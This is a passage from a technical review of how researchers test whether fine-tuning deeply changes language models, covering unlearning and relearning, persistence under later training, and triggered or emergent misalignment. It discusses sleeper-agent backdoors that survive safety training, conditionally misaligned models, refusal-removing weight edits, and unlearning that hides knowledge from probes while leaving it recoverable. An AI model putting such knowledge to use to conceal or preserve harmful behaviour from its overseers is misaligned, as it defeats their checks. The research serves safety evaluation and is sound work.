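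Researchers can check for damage by teaching the altered model and the control something that neither has seen, such as an invented vocabulary. If the altered model is slow to learn this too, its slow relearning of French is weak evidence that French was removed. For a simplified type of loss, Tran and Woo prove that the convergence delay can't exceed the gap between the starting loss and its minimum, multiplied by a measure of how difficult the optimisation is. A method could therefore slow relearning by making the model harder to train, without removing any information.

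The last row of the table is the result that unlearning aims for, but it came from a weaker test. Xu and colleagues retrained that model only on retain-set text. Separately, they measured how well different texts restored a model whose forget-set accuracy gradient ascent had reduced to zero:

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | Forget-set text | Retain-set text | Unrelated text |
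| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored more of the lost accuracy than training on a full-sized set of unrelated text. A test that trains only on retain-set or unrelated text can therefore miss an ability that the forget set would bring back. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, worked examples and four-bit compression of the weights recovered even less, all leaving the same model's accuracy at 0.03% or below. So failing to recover an ability with prompts is weak evidence that training can't recover it.

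### Teaching the answer or uncovering it

Fast recovery on the forget set can mislead in the opposite direction, because the relearning data may teach the model the answers again. This probably explains part of the result in the first row of the regimes table, where accuracy on the forget set reached 80.8% after relearning, above the original 78.9%. Recovery alone can't explain the extra 1.9 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained again on the texts used to test it.

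Training on unrelated text can't teach the content of the forget set, so the 65.7% it restored is better evidence that the knowledge survived. But gradient ascent had also ruined the model's general performance, which training on any ordinary text might help repair. A model that had never seen these abstracts would still predict many of their words, and without such a model's score we can't tell how much of the 65.7% is specific knowledge.

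Deeb and Roger avoid teaching the model the answers it is tested on by dividing the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on T and test it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing the facts in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. If accuracy on V returns, the information must have come from the weights.

Their definition of removal requires more than a low score. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer, the final weights should contain no information about which year is correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Retraining on T can show that this condition fails, but it can't prove that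 it holds.

They applied the test to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts included the dates of historical events, general exam questions and questions about hazardous science. Their unlearning methods used gradient ascent, disrupted the activations or trained on wrong answers, and they chose settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. They report the result as a recovery rate:

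recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method. This is strong evidence that the methods had mostly hidden the facts, although the rate somewhat overstates how much survived because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scores 60% on questions with four options and the unlearned one scores 53%, the rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores lowers the rate to 80%.

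The results differed for randomly generated birthdays that the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. Recovery was still high for the method that disrupts activations but below 35% for the other two. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so a rate below 35% could mean that almost nothing was left. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are more superficial and so easier to remove. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that testing unlearning on newly taught facts can make a method look better than it is.

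To check that the test can detect hidden facts, the researchers built a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of these (T) raised accuracy on the rest (V) to 83%. The researchers also tested an unlearning method designed to resist further fine-tuning. After a wide search of training settings, the model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with the same training. However, the test could miss hidden facts if unlearning blocked each one separately, because retraining on T would then leave the facts in V blocked.

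The held-out design suits facts better than skills. A model retrained on some French sentences learns grammar that applies to the rest, so no random split would make the two halves independent. A partial solution is to retrain on sentences that avoid certain words and then test whether the model knows what those words mean. The model never trained on French would need the same test, because some French words resemble English ones and others are easy to guess from context.

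### Similar sentences bring back more

Relearning also depends on how the retraining sentences are phrased. Yoon and colleagues studied this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama 2 model to forget 10 of the authors, then tried to recover their full names with two kinds of question. One set asked for other details about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in nearly the same words as the test questions, but about different authors. To measure the resemblance between two sentences, they used

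similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for those about the forgotten authors. Training on the first set consistently recovered more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on the first set brought forgotten names back, while training on the second set recovered nothing, even though its questions contained the missing names. Training on text that includes an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give it when asked.

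Yoon and colleagues trace this to the repeated wording of the answers. Unlearning made the standard phrase "The full name of the author is…" much less likely but suppressed the names less. Training on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the names returned with it. When they paraphrased the forget set in varied ways before unlearning, the suppression was more even, and no names returned after 50 unlearning steps.

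A sensitive relearning test should therefore use retraining sentences that have the same form as the test questions but cover different facts. Deeb and Roger used the same multiple-choice format for T and V. If retraining on text in a different form recovers nothing, the ability may still be there.

### Forecasting recovery without retraining

Relearning tests are expensive, since each model needs several training runs. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tried to predict their outcome from activations alone. They asked unlearned models about TOFU's forgotten authors and looked for the missing names in the middle and later layers. To do this they used the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

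scores = W · Norm(J · h)

J is the average effect that a small change in h has on the activations of a later layer, Norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that produces its output scores. A name counts as accessible if any part of it ranks in the top 10 at any of the chosen layers and positions. The test includes only questions where the model did not produce the name in its answer. If A is the share of these questions with an accessible name, then

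access score = (A of the unlearned model − A of the never-trained model) / (A of the original model − A of the never-trained model)

A score of 0 matches a model that never learned about the forgotten authors, and 1 matches the original model. The median score over 398 public models, made with eight unlearning methods, was 0.69.

Song and colleagues then retrained a subset of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct wording rose from less than half the original model's overlap to at least half. They then subtracted the never-trained model's share of revived answers, after the same retraining, from each model's share. Among models made with the same method, the rank correlation between the access score and this adjusted share averaged 0.45. It rose to 0.71 when the score also included a search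 for words from the answers. Models with higher access scores also tended to recover in fewer steps, with a correlation of −0.70.

These correlations are high enough to help decide which models to retrain first, but too low to replace retraining. Among models that had passed a standard forgetting test, the correlation was only 0.18. A forecast would be most useful for these models, since the others have already failed the test.

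The score also could not predict which facts would return. Given a random pair of facts, one that returned and one that didn't, the version of the score that Song and colleagues had fixed in advance ranked the returning fact higher 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Ranking facts by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer before retraining did slightly better, at 58.2%. One explanation they offer is that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, retraining on a few authors reopens it, and the details of that retraining determine which facts return.

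They also added a penalty for a high access score to the unlearning process. The strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that retraining revived rose from 28% to 39%. The penalty had made the names harder to detect with the lens without removing the information that retraining could use. A low access score is therefore unreliable evidence of forgetting if the model was trained to lower it.

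## Testing whether the new behaviour survives further training

Relearning tests train a model towards the ability it lost. Most later training has another purpose, such as teaching a chat model to write code, and it affects the earlier fine-tuning only by accident. Persistence is the share of the fine-tuned effect that remains after such training:

persistence = (B_later − B_base) / (B_tuned − B_base)

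B is any measured behaviour, and the subscripts refer to the fine-tuned model after the later training, the base model, and the fine-tuned model before the later training. A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means the model behaves like the base model again. The score can exceed 1 if later training strengthens the effect, or fall below 0 if it pushes the behaviour past the base model's level.

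Suppose the bilingual base model continues 2% of French prompts in English, and the English-only model continues 98% of them in English. Someone then trains the English-only model on maths problems, and the figure falls to 74%. Persistence is (74 − 2) / (98 − 2) = 0.75. But if the maths problems are written in English, they might push any model towards English. To check this, the researcher gives the base model the same maths training. If its figure rises from 2% to 26%, the earlier fine-tuning accounts for only 48 of the remaining points:

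adjusted persistence = (B_later − B_control) / (B_tuned − B_base) = (74 − 26) / 96 = 0.5

Four choices about the later training affect the score. The most important is how much of the data opposes the behaviour, which in this example means how many French prompts come with French answers. A simple count may understate the opposition. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that examples whose answers differ most from the model's own predictions do the most to reverse earlier training. The other three choices are the training method, its learning rate and the length of training. Because length affects the score, it is best to measure persistence at several points during the training. The researcher also needs to repeat the training with several seeds, because error bars calculated from the test prompts don't include the variation between runs.

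### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured how well behaviours persisted after being written directly into the weights as a permanent form of steering. They edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights, either strengthening a direction associated with short answers or weakening one associated with refusing harmful requests. The base model here is the instruction-tuned model before the edit.

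They then trained every edited model in two ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Roughly 260 of these (0.1%) were refusals. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used scores from a network that predicts human preferences. This network gave harmful answers low scores, so RLHF also opposed the refusal edit, but less directly than the refusals in SFT did. Neither dataset contained much that discouraged short answers. The table shows how well each edit persisted.

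| Model | Weakened refusal, SFT | Weakened refusal, RLHF | Brevity, SFT | Brevity, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The refusal edit cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. SFT raised it back to 61%, while RLHF left it at 7%. The brevity edit cut the average length of a brief answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The average was 68.6 tokens after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF.

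Glass and colleagues conclude that the more training works against an edit, the more the edit fades. This fits the averages, but they did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so they have not shown how it affects persistence. Their explanation also can't easily account for why brevity disappeared in SOLAR but survived fully in the Llama models, even though all these models were trained on the same data. The results also don't show that RLHF preserves edits better than SFT, because the SFT runs had more than twice as many steps and a peak learning rate ten times as high. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods.

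They also trained unedited models, and using those results as the control changes some of the scores. SFT returned the edited SOLAR's refusal rate to 62%, slightly above its original 60%, but raised the unedited SOLAR's rate to 79%. The edit was still lowering refusals by 17 points, so the adjusted persistence is 0.30 instead of −0.04. The average persistence for refusal after SFT rises from 0.31 to 0.38. The average for brevity after RLHF falls from 1.03 to 0.86, because RLHF also shortened the answers of most unedited models.

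Qwen's 0.29 for brevity reflects a different problem, which is that the original effect was small. Its answers were already short and the edit removed only about 14 tokens, so an increase of about 10 tokens during SFT erased most of the effect. There is also little evidence on variation between runs. Glass and colleagues repeated only one condition, RLHF on the Qwen model with weakened refusal, and the refusal rate ranged from 13% to 16% over five runs. That was one of the most stable conditions, so it gives little indication of how much the SFT results would vary.

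The behaviour's return was barely detectable in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured the strength of the steering direction in the edited matrices and found that later training had restored 0.4% of the edit on average, and under 2% in every run. A stricter measure, which counts only movement back towards the original weights, gave 0.09% on average and 0.79% at most. Across the 20 runs, recovery of the direction did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour.

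This is less surprising given how little fine-tuning moves weights. In the three Llama models, the refusal edit removed the direction from the matrices completely. SFT then moved the weights along that direction by less than 2% of its original strength, so it could have undone less than 2% of the edit even if all this movement had been back toward the original weights. Most of it was not, although training moved the weights about three times as far along the steering directions as along random ones.

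Glass and colleagues infer that the models regained the behaviour by another route. They showed that this did not require reversing the edit, but they did not trace the route and measured only the edited matrices. Finding the original change still in the weights is no evidence that the new behaviour has survived.

### Do fine-tuned models return to their pretrained behaviour?

One theory holds that fine-tuned models have a general tendency to go back to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. Here the pull is the later training, and each earlier dataset is a spring whose stiffness is its size:

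|D₁| · Δ₁ ∝ |D₂| · Δ₂

|D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model's outputs and each dataset. If pretraining used a trillion words and fine-tuning used 10 million, a small amount of later training should worsen the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

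The derivation treats the model as an ideal compressor of text, trained on all three datasets combined. In practice, models are fine-tuned on datasets in sequence, and the last one can have a large effect just because it came last. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they name as the main theoretical limitation. The formula therefore gives a possible reason why a small fine-tuning set might be easy to override, but the factor of 100,000 should not be taken as a prediction for a real model.

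The first of the two consequences they tested was that moving a model away from its pretrained state should be harder than moving it back. They saved checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training back towards the pretrained state gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, over three models and three datasets, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions used different training text, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

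The other test was to train Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small model, that had been pretrained on more data (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens were compared).

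These results are weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because the later data taught the opposite behaviour directly. Ordinary learning would also produce a decline, and larger or better-trained models may learn faster. Under the spring formula, a larger fine-tuning dataset should act as a stiffer spring and be harder to displace, but the behaviour declined fastest in the models with the most fine-tuning data. The formula describes fit to a dataset and the experiment measured behaviour, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but the experiment does not confirm the predicted dependence on data.

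Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different account of the same pattern. They split the change in a behaviour during SFT into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" from the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, with one-word answers and no generalisation between words, the rebound force is

rebound = −p · c₁ + (1 − p) · c₂

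where p is the probability that the model shows the new behaviour. c₁ measures how concentrated its answers are when it does, and c₂ how concentrated they are when it doesn't. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread over ten possibilities. If every refusal is identical, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals are spread over ten phrasings, the rebound is −0.08, about 11 times weaker. Fine-tuning on varied examples should therefore make a behaviour more persistent.

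This formula doesn't refer to pretraining, so the force should also act on a model that has learned to misbehave. Huang and colleagues tested this on three base models, with three seeds. They trained some to give safe answers and others to give harmful advice, then reversed the training. Both groups quickly returned to their starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. The rebound force can't reverse a behaviour by itself. In the simplified case, if the later data matched what the model already produced, the two forces would cancel and nothing would change.

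Huang and colleagues then compared four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten styles. As predicted, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. The same happened when the later training used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset not aimed at safety, which is closer to ordinary later training than Ji and colleagues' tests. But every model had already been trained briefly on Alpaca before the experiment, so training on it again would tend to bring back their earlier behaviour. A dataset new to the models would make a better test.

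A model that loses a new behaviour during further training doesn't always return to its original one. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in several models with small, targeted weight edits, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks. One edit changed the city where a person had worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. Cheng and colleagues report that lost edits often gave way to a common answer of a similar kind instead of the original one, but they describe only selected examples and don't say how often this happened. A low persistence score can therefore mean that a model has moved on to a third behaviour, so it is worth checking what the model now does before concluding that it went back.

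### Why a persistent behaviour need not be deep

Persistence depends on the later training as well as the behaviour, so high persistence doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning changed the model deeply. In each model given the refusal edit, SFT and RLHF started from the same edited weights, yet average persistence was 0.31 after one and 0.98 after the other. The original change was equally deep in both cases, so the difference must come from the later training. Two behaviours can be compared fairly only if the later training is similarly strong for both and opposes them to a similar degree.

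A rare trigger can make even a tiny change persistent. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the bilingual model to answer French prompts in English only if they contain a certain code word. If the word appears in one in a million ordinary texts, 10,000 examples of later training have about a 1% chance of containing it. The model will almost certainly never be trained to answer a triggered prompt differently, so the behaviour can survive even if a few weights produce it and a single triggered example would weaken it.

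Safety researchers know this problem from backdoored models, which misbehave only when a trigger appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported backdoors that persisted through safety training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found a related effect where nobody had designed a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

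After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no harmful answers to eight standard test questions. But when the prompt also asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original model's rate was zero. Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with a different chat dataset and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The effect is small. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers each, three seeds), and most of the ten came from two questions. The chat training seems to have removed most of the triggered behaviour, even though chat looks little like code. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% chat gave harmful answers to 25.0% of questions in the same Python format. If the model started at a similar rate before the chat training, the persistence of its triggered behaviour was under 2%. The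 experiment therefore shows that a test without the trigger can miss behaviour that remains, but it doesn't show that later training left the triggered behaviour untouched.

If a behaviour has a known trigger, researchers should measure its persistence both with and without the trigger. They can also add some triggered prompts with ordinary answers to the later training data. If a handful of these examples are enough to remove the behaviour, it had persisted only because the later data lacked them. If nobody knows the trigger, this test is impossible, and both high and low persistence are hard to interpret.

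### Why a fragile behaviour need not be shallow

There is some evidence that fragile changes tend to be small or confined to a few layers. Cheng and colleagues found that edits erased by later fine-tuning had changed the activations less than edits that survived, but they compared only 20 of each. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from pretraining. It suggests that an edit usually changes a few layers and relies on a single phrasing, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many forms and probably spreads it over many layers.

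Whether edited facts persist also depends heavily on the later training. Cheng and colleagues changed 100 facts in each of two models with an editing method called MEMIT. The table shows the share of edits that worked before and after two kinds of fine-tuning on reasoning questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
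| Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

The edits in GPT2-XL look more fragile than those in Llama 2 when the further training uses LoRA, but less fragile when it uses full fine-tuning. Because the order depends on the training method, fragility can't be a direct measure of how deep an edit is.

A behaviour can also disappear while the weights that introduced it stay unchanged. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with another method, AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited. The success rate fell from 100% to 60.3%. An edit depends on the layers around it, and changing those was enough to break many of the edits. Their claim that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removes more edits than fine-tuning every layer is doubtful, because one of their tables gives a success rate of 90.6% after fine-tuning every layer, while another gives 48.6% to 56.9% for what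 appears to be the same model and edits.

The test counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so 60.3% is closer to no preference than to a return to the original answers. Unedited Llama 2 scored 20% on a smaller set of 100 edits.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a behaviour leaves traces in a model after further training removes it. They trained Gemma 2 2B to give safe answers, reversed the training until its safety score returned to the starting level, and then measured the probability it gave to each token of the original safe answers. In one run, the typical probability was 25% before any safety training. After the reversal, it was 32% in a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and 35% in one that had received 1,024, although the behavioural measure showed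 zero persistence in both.

Some of this trace may have nothing to do with safety. The reversal used the same prompts as the safety training, so it could have made the model better at predicting any answer to them, and the base model in the comparison had not gone through the reversal. Models with more safety training may also have needed a longer reversal. Training a base model on only the unsafe answers would have shown how much of the increase came from the reversal. The reversal does not as easily explain why models with more safety training in the first stage learned faster when Huang and colleagues repeated that training, even though all the models started from about the same safety score. Reversing the behaviour had not removed everything the first stage changed.

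## Testing behaviour away from the training data

For the sixth measure, a researcher varies the inputs without changing the weights. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model prompts that differ from the fine-tuning data in known ways, and record where the two still behave alike.

### Sorting the test inputs

Suppose the English-only fine-tuning used short news articles. The test prompts are French, and the researcher sorts them into pairs of groups that differ in only one property.

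| Property | Closer to the fine-tuning data | Further from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | News | Recipes |
| Language | French with English names and quotations | French only |
| Format | Running prose | Dialogue or a table |
| Length of context | One sentence | Several pages |

For each group, the researcher compares the two models' task scores (here, how often each continues in French) and calculates the KL divergence between their predictions:

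KL = Σ p_tuned(w) · ln(p_tuned(w) / p_base(w))

The sum covers every possible next word w, and the researcher averages it over all positions in the group's texts. Both models have to read the same text. If the base model gives French words a total probability of 98% and the fine-tuned model gives them 2%, that difference alone contributes about 3.7 to the sum. If the fine-tuned model gives them 96%, it contributes only 0.008.

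Neither KL divergence nor a task score is enough by itself. KL divergence rises even if fine-tuning changed only the style of the answers, and a task score can fall for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning problems. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the required final line, against 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting failures may explain some of the apparent loss of reasoning. All three runs reasoned in Greek, so the behaviour targeted by the training varied much less between runs than the score did.

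Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models, so a comparison of KL divergence across languages should report it per word as well as per token.

One group of test inputs should be ordinary text like the pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on this kind of text, although most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million weights.

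### When the change disappears on other inputs

If the English-only model still continues French recipes in French, fine-tuning has not erased its ability to write French. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning added a conditional wrapper, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input resembles the fine-tuning data.

In the classic test, Kotha and colleagues (2024) translated prompts into languages that are rare on the web and so probably rare in fine-tuning data. According to *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), the models became better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but also more likely to answer harmful requests. Translation makes a prompt harder to understand, so an improvement is hard to explain unless fine-tuning had been suppressing the ability in English. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists this work among several analyses suggesting that some losses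 after fine-tuning reflect how a model accesses knowledge it still has.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) provides a contrast by testing real deletion, in models that look facts up in an external database. With the database intact, the overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones ranged from about 17% to 57% across six ways of phrasing the prompt. Deleting the facts from the database reduced the overlap to 7% to 10% for every phrasing. If no rewording brings an ability back, the result is consistent with erasure but doesn't prove it, because nobody can try every prompt.

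Dubiński and colleagues ran a newer test of conditional change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. They then asked the model matched pairs of general questions, with one question in each pair referring to the sea. The model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. When asked how to make money quickly, it gave no harmful answers to the general question and 4.3% harmful answers to the version about the maritime industry. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the questions did not mention the sea.

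The rates are low, and zero harmful answers in a sample of 100 would still allow a true rate of up to about 3%. But the matched pairs make it hard to attribute the difference to the questions. They also show that a change can be limited to one setting but broad within it, since the harmful answers appeared only in a sea-related setting but went well beyond poisoned recipes.

Researchers may not think to test the condition that triggers a behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Every prompt included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, and nearly always did with it. Many also claimed to be Hitler when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, an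 instruction with the opposite meaning but mostly the same words. The results varied widely between seeds. Sorting prompts by meaning alone would have put the two instructions far apart, so sorting by wording also helps. Format matters for a similar reason. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning on one style of request weakened safety most on requests in the same style.

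Unchanged outputs also don't establish that the model's internals are unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their outputs is small. So if the English-only model behaves normally on recipes, its French has survived in some usable form, but its activations on recipes may have changed considerably.

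### When the change spreads

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of fine-tuning on a narrow task changing a model's behaviour elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

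The natural inference is that the training altered something that coding and conversation share. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that it wore away the effects of earlier safety training, so that the model fell back towards its pretrained behaviour. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a version of the latter fine-tuned on insecure code. All three processed the insecure-code data. At each layer, Giordani took the activations for the first 64 tokens of each answer and calculated

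v = average for the instruction-tuned model − average for the pretrained model

and then the position of each model's activations z along that direction:

s = (z · v) / ‖v‖

The insecure-code model was close to the instruction-tuned model in the early layers but grew closer to the pretrained model in deeper layers. It also assigned a sample harmful answer about the same probability as the pretrained model did, while the instruction-tuned model assigned that answer a much lower probability.

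This is consistent with a partial return to pretrained behaviour, but s measures movement only along the direction v. Suppose that, along v, the pretrained model is at 0, the instruction-tuned model at 10 and the insecure-code model at 6. The insecure-code model could also have moved 20 units at right angles to v, and it would then be further from both other models than they are from each other. The direction v also includes everything that instruction tuning changed on this text, such as how the model handles the chat format, so movement along v may not involve safety. The layer-by-layer comparison used the fine-tuning data as its test text, so it can't show how far the change spread to other text.

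Giordani examined the spread separately, by finding the main directions in which instruction tuning had changed the final layer's activations on insecure code and on harmful conversations. The second most important direction for code closely resembled the most important one for conversations. This similarity may reflect a shared safety mechanism, or it may be a general effect of instruction tuning that would appear on any text. Repeating the calculation on harmless conversations would help to distinguish between these explanations.

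Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. The two shifts had moderate to high overlap, but some evaluation questions were affected much more than others. Activations recorded on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned each answer would be afterwards, so where a change spreads depends partly on the model's earlier state.

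How broadly fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour also depends on the rest of the training data. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with as little as 10% ordinary chat, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to at most 2.1% of standard questions, compared with 43.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. GPT-4o showed the same contrast at lower rates. Adding chat made a broad change mostly conditional on the prompt, probably by giving the model examples of where the new behaviour should stop. Two models can therefore differ in how broadly their behaviour changes without one having been altered more deeply than the other.

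### How a small change can spread

A change can affect every input and still be tiny. Take the smallest possible kind of change to a weight matrix, with only one independent direction, written ΔW = uvᵀ. For an input x, it alters the layer's output by

ΔW x = (v · x) u

The number v · x measures how much of the direction v the input contains. If v is present in all text, and v · x is always about 5, then every output shifts by about 5u. If v is present only in Python formatting, the outputs shift by about 5u on Python code and stay the same everywhere else. The broad change and the conditional change can have the same rank and weight distance. A single broad change near the output could suppress French on every prompt.

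In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found something similar in practice. When they fine-tuned models on new facts, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued, and only then declined permanently. They trace the collapse to a shift shared by all the facts. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back. The later decline was instead a gradual loss of individual facts.

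Du and colleagues' refusal experiments provide similar evidence, since removing one direction almost eliminated refusals in some models. If a behaviour spreads far beyond the training data, that is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning altered something shared. But the change may involve only one direction out of thousands, so its size has to be measured separately.

### Change by position in the answer

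An average over a whole answer can hide a change confined to a few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, therefore calculated the KL divergence separately at each token position t:

KL(t) = average of KL(p_tuned(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the request and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the part of the answer before position t. The pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B all processed the same 330 harmful requests with fixed harmful answers from another model. In both families, the divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones.

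The first few words of an answer also had a large effect on behaviour. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with a standard refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the chat model continued it harmfully 42% to 57% of the time. Much of the difference between the two models was therefore in the first few words of their answers.

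Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on 256 examples in which an answer often started harmfully and then turned into a refusal. The divergence at later positions rose, and the chat model continued harmful openings only 3% to 5% of the time. This supports using the curve to measure how far into an answer safety training reaches, but not to measure which layers changed.

The curve needs a baseline, because two models may agree more at later positions after any kind of fine-tuning. Later words are often easier to predict, since the text before them leaves fewer options. Plotting the same curve for harmless answers, and for two reruns of the fine-tuning, would show how much of the decline is specific to safety.

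KL divergence doesn't show whether fine-tuning made a harmful word more or less likely, because it rises in both cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that presents the training examples in stages.

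A model can still represent the harm late in an answer, where the divergence is low. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and read the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers went on. The information was available but had little influence on the next word unless something brought it into use.

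### The Tuning Contribution score

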